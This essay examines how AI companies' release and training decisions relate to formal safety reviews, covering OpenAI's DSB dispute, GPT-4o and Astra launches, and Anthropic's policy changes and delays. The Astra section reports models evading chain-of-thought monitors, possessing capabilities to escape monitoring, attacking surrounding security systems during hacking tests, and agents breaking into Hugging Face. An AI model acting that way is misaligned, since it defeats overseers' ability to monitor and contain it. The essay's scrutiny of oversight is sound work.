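In a video deposition that the court played in May 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, said Altman had told her the legal department had determined that a new model did not need to go through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No". Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports that Murati then checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that he and Altman were saying different things. To be safe, she made sure that the model went through the DSB.

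Murati took part in both conversations and described them under oath, but she could not know what Kwon had told Altman beforehand or how Altman had understood it. Lawyers often give qualified answers, and an executive in a hurry can hear "this probably doesn't need review" as "this doesn't need review". Her testimony is better evidence that Altman's statement was false than that he knew it was false. Peters writes that she accused Altman of lying, while Futurism's *Under Oath* uses the milder word "incorrectly", which fits the reported evidence better.

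Murati now runs a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab, so she has some interest in damaging OpenAI. But in the same deposition she said that she had wanted Altman back in 2023 and that the board that dismissed him had not followed a trustworthy process. She said her criticism of him was entirely about management.

Most of the other accounts that seem to corroborate hers trace back to her. Sutskever made the same accusation in a section about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, in a 52-page memo he sent to the independent directors in 2023. In his deposition on 1 October 2025, he said that all the screenshots in that section had come from Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon, and he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. He had thought at the time that he knew Altman's position on the review, and had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

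According to thezvi's summary, Hagey's account also drew on Murati's screenshots, but it adds that the company's head lawyer denied giving the advice. McCauley repeated the accusation in her deposition. In a news report reposted by SarkariForms, she says Altman made the claim before a launch in India, which seems to confuse the GPT-4 Turbo dispute with the earlier Bing trial. The four accounts therefore rely on one first-hand witness and the lawyer's denial, which supports her.

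The accounts also conflict on whether OpenAI eventually sent GPT-4 Turbo to the DSB. thezvi writes as if the company had decided not to, and calls that decision "not crazy". Murati testified under oath that she did send it, and her account deserves more weight because she was describing her own action.

Altman's reported replies were general. He told the court he believed he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson. OPB reported that when Musk's lawyer asked whether he always told the truth, Altman said he was sure there had been times in his life when he had not. Lopatto and Field's notes on the cross-examination include no answer from him about Kwon or the DSB.

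If Murati is right, the model would have bypassed the review had she believed Altman's statement. The review went ahead because she doubted what her superior had told her and asked a colleague. What the DSB then did with the model is unknown, so it is unclear how informal talk and formal approval were related in this case.

### The 2024 review and the trial

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI. In May 2024, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, replied in The Economist to an article in which Toner and McCauley had argued that AI companies could not govern themselves. According to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024), Taylor and Summers wrote that the review had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern "necessitated Mr. Altman's replacement".

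That finding concerns whether the board had to replace Altman. It could be correct even if Microsoft bypassed the DSB in India and Altman misreported the GPT-4 approvals, because a board may reasonably respond to such failures without dismissing the CEO. thezvi, who thinks Altman deserved to lose his job, also concludes that the board acted over dishonesty and poor management rather than AI safety. Zilis testified that, in her view, the investigators had not told the public what really happened.

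In the trial, Musk wanted the defendants to pay money towards OpenAI's charitable work, as Fortune (2026) reported. A court could rule for or against him without deciding whether any model had needed the DSB's approval. When Musk's lawyers asked to put questions about AI safety, the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, warned them about contempt of court, according to Lopatto and Field.

Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner mainly to attack Altman's credibility, as Axios noted. That purpose probably affected their questions. Once a former colleague has called a witness untruthful, a lawyer trying to discredit that witness has little reason to ask which day the DSB met, who attended or what its members had read.

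### GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the first major model to which OpenAI applied the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, with the SAG as adviser. A Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the Sun Journal, describes the process. The release is the best documented case of an informal agreement before formal approval at an AI company, because a member of OpenAI's preparedness team who took part in the agreement described it. He spoke anonymously and not under oath.

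OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May. In April, the team member realised there would be little time for testing and spoke with senior leaders, including Murati. They agreed on a "fallback plan" to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the tests revealed anything alarming. The team then rehearsed the tests and scheduled human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that work could start as soon as the model arrived. It also warned the SAG that time to analyse the results would be limited. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May.

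Three other people familiar with the matter, whom the newspaper also did not name, were more critical. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. They said that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush, and that the evaluations took only a week despite complaints from employees. Before the tests began, OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party.

The party is probably the least useful detail, though the most memorable. Companies book rooms early and can cancel a party more easily than a product launch. The party shows that management expected the model to pass, but many of the dismayed employees expected that too.

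The fallback plan is better evidence because it shows what the leaders had settled and what they had left open. They had not settled which version of GPT-4o the public would get. They had named a kind of test result that would stop the newer version, and they had a replacement ready. The April conversation was good preparation for that choice. The leaders could reject the newer model without missing their date, which probably gave the tests more influence over the choice.

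Both branches of the plan ended in a May launch, and the published account mentions no option to postpone. The SAG received a warning about its timetable, but the account does not say that anyone asked for its view of the plan. Its advice could hardly have changed the date unless it had also found something wrong with the older version. The formal step therefore looks like ratification of the launch, which OpenAI had effectively decided on no later than April.

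The team member says his team had already tested the older version, which may have given the leaders enough evidence to commit to launching it. He does not say that the SAG had reviewed the results. If it had, the leaders had a sound basis for fixing the date in April. Otherwise, they relied on evidence that their own advisers had yet to assess.

As described, the plan also covered alarming results but not unclear ones, which a week of testing can easily produce. A score might fall just under a threshold, or testers might be unable to reproduce a worrying answer. Somebody would have had to decide quickly whether such a result counted as alarming, knowing that if it did, the company would launch an inferior product. The account doesn't identify who would have made that decision, and apparently no test result required it.

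OpenAI denied that it had cut corners. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the launch had been stressful for its teams, but that the company had tested the model extensively, both internally and externally, and had initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. Delaying those features shows that parts of the plan could still change, though Held did not say whether the SAG had asked for the delay. The preparedness team member said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed". The team member said the team had resolved not to work that way again, and Held promised more time in future.

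Two former employees made wider complaints. Jan Leike, who had co-led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, said the company repeatedly rushed safety work to meet shipping dates. He had left in February, before the April agreement, so his remarks are evidence of the company's usual practice, not of what happened with GPT-4o.

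### How long outside testers have had

OpenAI's promise of more time is hard to check, because companies seldom publish how long their own staff spent testing a model. They are more open about how long outside testers spent. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the durations disclosed in system cards and testers' reports. miclchen compiled the list with an AI model's help, checked only part of it and advises readers to consult the originals. The selection below covers work by METR, the UK's AI Security Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

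| Model | Release | Outside tester | Disclosed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | April 2025 | METR | 15 days in the system card; three weeks in METR's report |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
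| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before its launch in March 2023, but did not disclose how long each expert had access to the model. Comparisons that sometimes set those seven months against the figures above therefore exaggerate the decline. Since late 2024 the durations have shown no steady trend, and the testers were often examining different risks. Nearly all the durations fall short of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks. GPT-5 came closest, as METR received its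 first version four weeks before release.

A single figure for testing time can mislead, as it can with GPT-4o. Outside testers had access to various versions of the model from early March 2024, about ten weeks before launch, but the preparedness evaluations took one week. The outside testers also kept working until late June, well after the launch. Long access to early versions can reveal a good deal about a model, but it cannot replace testing the version the company releases.

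A tester may need only a week if it has tested similar models before, so short access does not in itself show that a company had already made its decision. The case of Claude Opus 4.6 is more troubling. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received a first version on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. It expected to need significant time to design suitable experiments, and declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. The launch date therefore did not depend on Apollo's assessment, although Anthropic may have had enough evidence from its own tests and from two government institutes. It is unclear whether Anthropic had already decided to release the model before it gave its approval.

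The timing of Claude Sonnet 4.5's release, in September 2025, was also tight. The AI Security Institute received the model seven days before launch, and Anthropic acknowledged the "fairly short notice" and "very rapid turnaround". An outside tester with a week can report a serious flaw, but the company then has only days to investigate and fix it unless someone agrees to delay the launch.

### Why disputes are a poor sample

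A release that the DSB examined carefully and approved on time would probably not appear in these accounts, because it would have given people little reason to leak, resign or testify. The public record does not show how many models and features the DSB reviewed, so these few disputes could be a large or small share of its work.

Other pressures, such as confidentiality agreements, hide failures. In June 2024 current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to release workers from confidentiality agreements that kept them from warning the public about risks. thezvi adds that OpenAI had used such agreements aggressively, with employees' equity at stake. Staff who saw a bypass may have kept quiet. Nobody can say whether the known cases make OpenAI's record look worse or better than it was.

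Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI because its board dismissed its chief executive, and a co-founder later sued the company. No comparable dispute has made public the internal messages of Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so the lack of testimony about them does not show that they follow their rules more closely.

Even within OpenAI, the people who gathered the evidence were looking for faults. Sutskever testified that after he told the independent directors of his concerns about Altman, they asked him for screenshots. The directors were considering whether to dismiss Altman, so they had no reason to ask for examples of releases on which the DSB had done its job.

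## What the companies say about their own decisions

The directors and lawyers who gathered the testimony were looking for releases that had gone wrong, whereas a company describing its own releases has an interest in showing that they went well, and it chooses what to disclose. Company accounts are still useful because they contain dates and test results that no witness has supplied, and some admissions that reflect badly on the company. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed enough to reconstruct at least part of several release and training decisions from 2025 and 2026.

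### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached this conclusion "last night", after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It gave the news to Axios first. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and promised to have government agencies and some AI safety organisations test the model.

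In the same post, OpenAI wrote that it was testing its safeguards more heavily to make them "appropriate for a deployment of these capabilities". Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the company would eventually release the model. OpenAI seems to have decided by 10 August that Astra would reach the public in some form, three weeks before it determined the model's risk level. This was a loose commitment, since "eventually" sets no date and a failed safeguard could have delayed the launch for months. The SAG and the leadership still had to decide when to release the model, to whom, and with what protections.

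| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 6 August | Concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities |
| 7 August | Announced the finding and paused Astra work that fell short of the new security requirements |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release |
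| 3 September | Published the system card and began the rollout |
| 9 September | Revised the system card's account of the alignment tests |

OpenAI gives fairly detailed evidence for the Critical designation. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI distrusted the score. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used another that it recalled from its training. The company built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's experts also had the model attack a widely used browser. It succeeded after 29 hours against a version that turned out to lack some protections, and needed another 12 hours to break the official release.

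Irregular, a security company that tested Astra before the launch, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but it never broke a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have cited these results to argue for the lower designation, which would have required less of it. It chose the higher one, which is some evidence that the people assessing the model were not just looking for the convenient answer.

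The system card also contains the clearest public statement of who approved the release. OpenAI wrote that an internal Safeguards Report informed "our Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. Both formal steps therefore took place, and under the company's framework Altman or someone he had designated was responsible for the determination. OpenAI did not say which of them made it, or when. The sentence most naturally means that the advisory group agreed with the leadership, but it would also be true if the group had asked for conditions that the leadership rejected.

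The role of the SSC, the board's committee, is harder to establish. OpenAI did not mention the committee in its post of 1 September or in its *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the launch, and does not appear to have published a record of the committee clearing Astra. Days later, when Christiano joined the committee, the OpenAI Foundation wrote that it "provides governance over safety and security practices across all of OpenAI". This describes a standing responsibility but does not show what the committee did about Astra. The committee can delay a release but need not approve one, so it could have examined Astra closely and let it pass, or heard about the launch after the date was fixed.

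The evidence on how well Astra could be monitored was incomplete at release. OpenAI relies partly on automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. The company reported that Astra could sometimes evade these monitors when instructed to. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93 percent of samples, compared with 48 percent for Sol, and could do much harder mathematics without writing out its reasoning. The institute concluded that Astra had capabilities that could help it escape monitoring. It could not complete its tests of the model working as an agent, and said that limited time had made its analysis less thorough.

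OpenAI answered that it relies mainly on the model's alignment, with monitoring as a second layer, and that Astra had evaded monitors in tests that told it to. This is a reasonable argument for a cautious launch, but it makes the alignment tests more important, and OpenAI later had to qualify its description of them. In the test that drew most directly on the Hugging Face incident, the company gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do this in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did.

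On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how this test related to Astra's training, and added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". If the internal Safeguards Report already contained these qualifications, the revision only made the public version match it. If not, the SAG and the leadership approved the release on a more favourable description of the evidence than the one in the revised card. OpenAI could show which is true by publishing the relevant page of the report.

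The alternatives OpenAI described publicly were all ways of releasing the model. They were to restrict advanced cyber work to a small group of testers, refuse more requests from risky accounts, and set its monitors to interrupt some legitimate tasks, and OpenAI did all three. It has not disclosed whether anyone proposed waiting for the AI Security Institute to finish. On 1 September, OpenAI told reporters that the broadly available version was coming soon but declined to give a time frame, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The rollout began two days later, so someone at the company had very probably chosen the date before OpenAI spoke to reporters, but the most useful fact still missing is when they chose it.

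### The release that did not happen

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout over safety concerns its own researchers had raised, and dates the halt to 28 September. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision that day, so OpenAI may have made it earlier. OpenAI said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Four weeks before the reported halt, it had called the first Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it was better at staying within its authorised scope.

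The public record does not identify who stopped the release, and the news story is consistent with several explanations. Researchers may have persuaded the product team to withdraw the model before anyone prepared a report for the SAG. The SAG may have found the safeguards insufficient, or Altman may have decided against the launch after a conversation with the head of research. The SSC could also have used its power to delay the release.

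A cancelled release shows that the outcome was still open when the objection arrived, and that somebody with enough authority took it seriously. To credit the SAG, an outsider would need to know that the company's leaders still wanted to launch when the group met, and that they changed their minds because of what it said. If researchers and executives had already agreed to stop, a formal refusal would only have confirmed their decision. That might be satisfactory for safety, and quicker than waiting for a committee, but the protection would then depend on whether researchers could get an executive's attention, which no published rule guarantees.

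Cancelling a model also leaves less of a public record than releasing one. OpenAI promises to publish its tests and reasons for major deployments, but that promise doesn't apply to a model that never reaches customers. Outsiders therefore have the least information about the decisions that review may have affected most.

An earlier case at Anthropic is better documented because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, talked about it. In February 2025, members of the company's safety team warned him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was close to launch, might help someone make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report, describes the pressure on him. Competitors were about to present their own models, and he was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. Amodei told the team to take the time it needed. After almost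 a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

This account has most of what the GPT-6.1 story lacks: a named decision-maker, a specific worry, a test that addressed it and a result. Anthropic's policy would have required the company to weaken the model or postpone it further if the worry had proved correct and stronger safeguards could not be applied at once. But the account relies heavily on Amodei, who called the delay "painful" and who comes out of the story well. It also doesn't mention the Responsible Scaling Officer, who shared such decisions with the chief executive under the policy as it stood that May. As told, the warning went straight to Amodei and he acted on it, so the effective decision to delay came from a successful informal conversation.

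### A security standard that changed before a launch

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended its Responsible Scaling Policy. On 22 May, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards for models that might substantially help people with basic technical knowledge make weapons capable of mass harm. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could give such help, though it had not established that it could. Under the policy, this was enough to require the stricter safeguards immediately.

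Before the amendment, ASL-3 security had to withstand attempts by both employees and outsiders to steal the model's weights. The new version no longer required it to withstand attempts by any employee with access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic described such people as sophisticated insiders and called the change minor. It did not publish how many staff the exception covered, which could be a handful of engineers or a large part of the technical staff.

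Critics argued that if Anthropic's security had already met the old standard, the company had little reason to change the standard eight days before the launch. They inferred that it might have been out of compliance from the time it could no longer rule out the dangerous capability until the amendment took effect. They did not claim to have proved this, and they offered innocent explanations themselves. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that cost too much to keep. A late security assessment might have found a weakness, and the company might have restricted access until it had amended the policy. Or it might have reached its finding about the model only after 14 May, in which case it complied throughout but left itself about a week between that finding and the release.

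Anthropic defended the change by arguing that theft contributes little to the danger of amateurs building weapons, and that the risks from models able to do an entry-level researcher's work do not depend on theft. The critics replied that somebody may steal a model for other reasons, and that it can then spread to anyone. Anthropic gave no public reason at the time for making the change that week.

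A more general defence of late amendments is that a company writing a voluntary policy years ahead has to guess at the risks, and may learn as a model approaches release that a requirement was too strict. That is true, but one purpose of publishing a policy is to let outsiders object before the company applies it, and an amendment eight days before a launch gives them little time to do so. Anthropic could have kept the old standard and announced a temporary exception, giving its reasons, or opened the amendment to comment and released Opus 4 a few weeks later. There is no public sign that it considered either course. To its credit, the company publishes a comparison of each new version of the policy with the last, which made the change easy to find.

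This case is hard to classify as a bypass. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may have signed every document in the right order, but they would have been comparing the company's security with a standard it had just relaxed. If Anthropic relaxed the standard so that the release could go ahead, it had effectively decided to release before the amendment, and the later approval confirmed that decision. Three internal dates would help to show whether this happened: when Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the capability, when it last assessed its security against the old standard, and when somebody first proposed the change.

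### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI began pausing work in July 2026, before it had any finding about Astra. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running its frontier models in research clusters (groups of computers used for experiments) in any run that could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then examined the remaining workloads one at a time before letting them resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning also covered some of Astra's training.

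By 18 August that pause was over, but a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI prioritized those for safety and alignment research. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run also remained on hold. OpenAI said that before starting that run, it wanted smaller training runs to show how the models behaved, checks that the safeguards worked, and more evidence of alignment. The new monitoring required a lot of computing power, roughly 20 percent of the amount used by the activity it monitored.

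OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and disclosed this four days later, while continuing to hold back some smaller experimental runs. The large run was for future versions of Astra, so restarting it was a separate decision from the September launch. OpenAI explained the restart by saying that the new safety and security requirements were now in place. It had earlier said it was also waiting for results from the smaller runs, but it did not publish them. It may well have had good results, but readers can see only that it built the protections it had promised, not how it judged the models' behaviour before going ahead.

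Readers also cannot tell who made the judgment, because both posts refer to the decision-maker only as "we". OpenAI did not mention the SAG, the SSC or any executive in connection with the pause or the restart. The only people it identified by function were the teams on call for serious alarms, who can stop a run in the middle of the night. Much more senior people presumably have the authority to restart the company's largest run, but OpenAI has described that authority less precisely.

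### Anthropic's six weeks and fourteen days

Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on his own website on 30 November 2026, that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. Amodei argues in the essay that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, including whether they will hold a model back when something looks wrong.

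Anthropic delayed training its latest AI model by six weeks to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He called six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

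Amodei also described how Anthropic was using the delay. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models), to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and was reviewing its training data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that the company had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for some of the delay.

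Anthropic had made the decision well before the essay. Its S-1, the prospectus a company files before selling shares to the American public, is dated 26 October. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, Anthropic said there that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". The effective decision therefore came at least five weeks before the announcement and before the run was due to begin. It also came before the company's stock market debut on 19 November, whereas the news coverage came afterwards.

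Press accounts say Amodei announced the delay, but not who proposed it, who approved it or whether anyone argued for a longer one. Outsiders also can't check the original November date because, as Tech Trenches points out, only Anthropic's documents show when the run was supposed to start. Tech Trenches adds that only Anthropic will judge when its safeguards are ready. It still accepts that the company delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

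The second measure was a 14-day waiting period after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier of capabilities. During that time, Anthropic will not use the model in research meant to make future models more capable, so that human researchers have time to study it first. It may still use the model for safety and security research once it has confirmed that internal use is safe. Amodei presented this as an experiment and a first step towards a limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human involvement.

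Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a dangerous level of capability, in which case the waits would total twelve weeks. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic alone decides the boundary between capabilities research and safety research, and that much ordinary work could cross it.

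These are strong objections to the wait as a way to slow the whole field, but it is easier to defend as a decision procedure inside one company. OpenAI's published rules set no minimum time between receiving evidence and making a decision, while Anthropic has now set one for a particular use of its own models. Two weeks is long enough for staff to find and report some kinds of problem before the model is used to develop its successor. But Anthropic has not published who would receive such a report, or whether that person could extend the wait.

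### Why the record on training is thinner

Customers, journalists and regulators want to know what a newly released model can do, and the system card has become the standard place to tell them. Astra's system card at least showed that the SAG made a recommendation and the leadership made a determination. Neither OpenAI's restart of 28 August nor Anthropic's delay came with a comparable document, and outsiders learned of both only after the fact.

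The companies have defensible reasons for this. A training schedule would show competitors when to expect the next model, and a description of what a computing cluster lacks would help anyone trying to break into it. A company can also interrupt a run that goes badly. But a model can do harm before any release, as happened when agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation.

In September, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation, and eventually a full safety case, before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This would be a partial remedy. For the run of 28 August, the rule would have required someone to write down why the new protections were adequate, what the smaller runs had shown and which results would make the company stop again. Even if OpenAI kept the document private, an auditor or a director could later compare its date with the date of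 the restart.

The proposal's weak point is the timing. If a team writes a safety case after a training run has started, there is already pressure to continue, and the people writing it may be the ones who most want to. The safety case would have the most influence if the company required it before committing the computing power, and if the person judging it were not responsible for the training schedule. It would also help to name in advance who can refuse. Otherwise, the safety case could become another document completed after the decision has in effect been made.

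### What the companies gain from these accounts

When a company says a model is too dangerous to release immediately, it is also saying that the model is very capable. OpenAI announced on 7 August that Astra might be able to break into well-defended systems by itself, and Axios suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading company slowing a model because of cyber concerns. OpenAI gained a reputation for caution and some advance publicity. But the decision also delayed research and required extra computing, so dismissing the announcement as marketing would be too cynical. Still, OpenAI chose to give a story about its own restraint to one news outlet first, which is a reason to read its account with some caution.

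Anthropic's delay appeared in two documents. In the prospectus, the company listed it among the risk factors and warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. The essay presented the delay as an example for the industry to follow. Both descriptions can be accurate. The prospectus is probably better evidence that the delay happened, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties, but the essay contains far more about the reasons for it.

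The delay did little to interrupt Anthropic's product releases. The company released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, though it was also holding some newer models back from general release until its defences against misuse improved. A late training run affects releases months afterwards, when the next model is late. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay. Tech Trenches, which is hostile to the company, notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise may not have been a reward for caution.

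Some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic feared that executives would put commercial interests ahead of safety, and some thought the companies should stop training new models altogether, according to an Axios report summarised by Business Today. The report was based on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. OpenAI replied that it had introduced requirements that could slow future releases. Anthropic replied that it might hold releases back even at a commercial cost, and that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe. In Business Today's account, neither company said who a worried employee would have to convince.

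The most credible parts of the companies' accounts are the ones they had reason to leave out. On the day it launched Astra, OpenAI told the public that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor and that a government institute had not had time to finish testing it. Anthropic admitted that smaller-scale research continued during its delay. Favorable claims need more support, and the simplest kind is a prediction that outsiders can check. For example, Anthropic could publish, before January, the security and alignment results it requires to begin pretraining and name the person who will decide whether it has met them.

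## Why committees settle matters before they meet

A document such as Astra's system card can show that a committee gave its recommendation, but not whether the matter was already settled when the members met. Social scientists have offered several explanations for why the real decision may come before a committee meets. They were writing about schools, hospitals, foreign ministries and central banks, so their work can only suggest what may be happening at AI companies.

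### Formal structure and daily work

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why modern organisations have so many official positions, departments and procedures when earlier research had found that people often break or ignore the rules. The usual answer was that formal structure helps coordinate complicated work. Meyer and Rowan added that organisations also adopt the structures that courts, professions and the public expect of a responsible organisation. Whether or not these structures improve the work, they bring legitimacy, which helps an organisation attract resources and survive. Meyer and Rowan call the rules behind these structures "myths" because people take their value for granted, though the rules may still be useful.

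General rules often fit particular cases badly, and an organisation that enforced all of them strictly would slow its work and create a public record of its failures. Many organisations therefore keep the formal structure but let daily work diverge from it, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Staff coordinate informally, managers trust professionals instead of inspecting them, and evaluation becomes ceremonial. Outsiders such as boards of trustees and government agencies often cooperate by accepting credentials at face value, since this is easier and more predictable than checking the work.

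Meyer and Rowan expect less decoupling where customers can easily judge what an organisation produces. An AI company finds out fairly quickly whether customers like a model, but even specialists struggle to judge whether it is safe enough. If the theory applies to these companies, their safety reviews are more likely than their product work to diverge from the written procedure.

The theory also predicts that organisations in one industry will have similar formal structures and varied practices. METR found many common elements in twelve AI companies' safety policies, but companies that face the same dangers may have good reasons to write similar rules. The theory does not predict whether practice will be laxer or stricter than the rules. For example, Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos Preview from general sale was more cautious than its framework required.

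### Influence without a refusal

Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, said in private that public opinion had forced the Office to change its policy only once, in a dispute over Venezuela. The political scientist Carl Friedrich, writing in the 1930s, thought Crowe had forgotten what officials did almost every day. They discussed how Parliament and the public would react to a move, and avoided moves that would cause trouble. When they judged this correctly, they never had to reverse a policy, so outsiders who counted reversals would miss the influence of Parliament and the public.

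Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. He held that a person or group who has forced even one reversal probably influences many other decisions in the same setting. He did not claim that a body which has never forced a reversal must be influential.

If an AI company's safety committee once rejected a product team's safeguards, the team would probably bring stronger ones the next time. The committee might then approve ten launches in a row, each of them safer because the team had anticipated its objections. The team would need to know what the committee would refuse, and it would learn this partly through informal conversations.

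People can also respond to an expected objection in harmful ways. Friedrich believed that fear of Liberal opinion had made Britain's foreign secretary, Lord Grey, hesitate disastrously before the First World War. A product team that knows which test results alarm the committee might drop those tests instead of fixing the danger. A member of the SAG, whose advice OpenAI's leadership can reject, may also see little point in objecting to a launch that the leadership seems set on. The minutes would show an approval whether the team or the committee had adjusted to an expected reaction.

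### A model of the pre-meeting

Swank and Visser (2007), in *Is Transparency to no avail?*, presented what they believed was the first formal analysis of pre-meetings. In their model, a committee must either approve a project or keep the status quo, which is worth zero. The project is worth p + μ, where p is a known negative number and μ is equally likely to be h or −h. Since p + h is positive, the project is worth doing when μ is h and harmful when it is −h.

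Each member has a private view of the conditions. A competent member's view is always right, and an incompetent member's view is no better than a coin toss. Members do not know whether they are competent themselves, only how likely it is. They want the decision that is best for the public, but they also want the public to think them competent. If the committee approves the project, a member's payoff is

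p + μ + λr

where r is the public's estimate of the probability that this member is competent, and λ is the weight the member gives to it. If the committee rejects the project, the payoff is λr. Members differ only in λ.

In the main version of the model, the public never learns what the conditions were, so it judges members by whether they agree. Competent members always agree, so a disagreement proves that at least one member is incompetent. If the whole discussion is public, members still do best by being honest, because a member's own view is more likely than not to match the majority's. The committee then makes the best decision its information allows. But any disagreement hurts the members' reputations, so they all gain by settling the matter privately first and then presenting a united front.

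The pre-meeting can also change the decision itself. In an example with invented numbers, three members each have a 50 percent chance of being competent, and the project gains 4 in good conditions and loses 16 in bad ones. If all three have favourable views, there is a 96 percent chance that conditions are good, and the project gains 3.3 on average. If only two do, the chance is 75 percent and the project loses 1 on average. The committee should therefore approve only when all three views are favourable. If the public expects it to follow that rule, an approval raises the public's estimate of each member's chance of being competent to 64 percent, while a rejection, which may hide a disagreement, lowers it to 46 percent.

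Now suppose that only two views are favourable. Compared with rejecting the project, approving it produces an expected loss of 1 and raises each member's reputation by 0.18. Any member with a λ above about 5.5 would prefer to approve, even though the whole committee knows the project is expected to make a loss. This distortion is limited, because an approval raises members' reputations less once the public expects approvals on weaker evidence.

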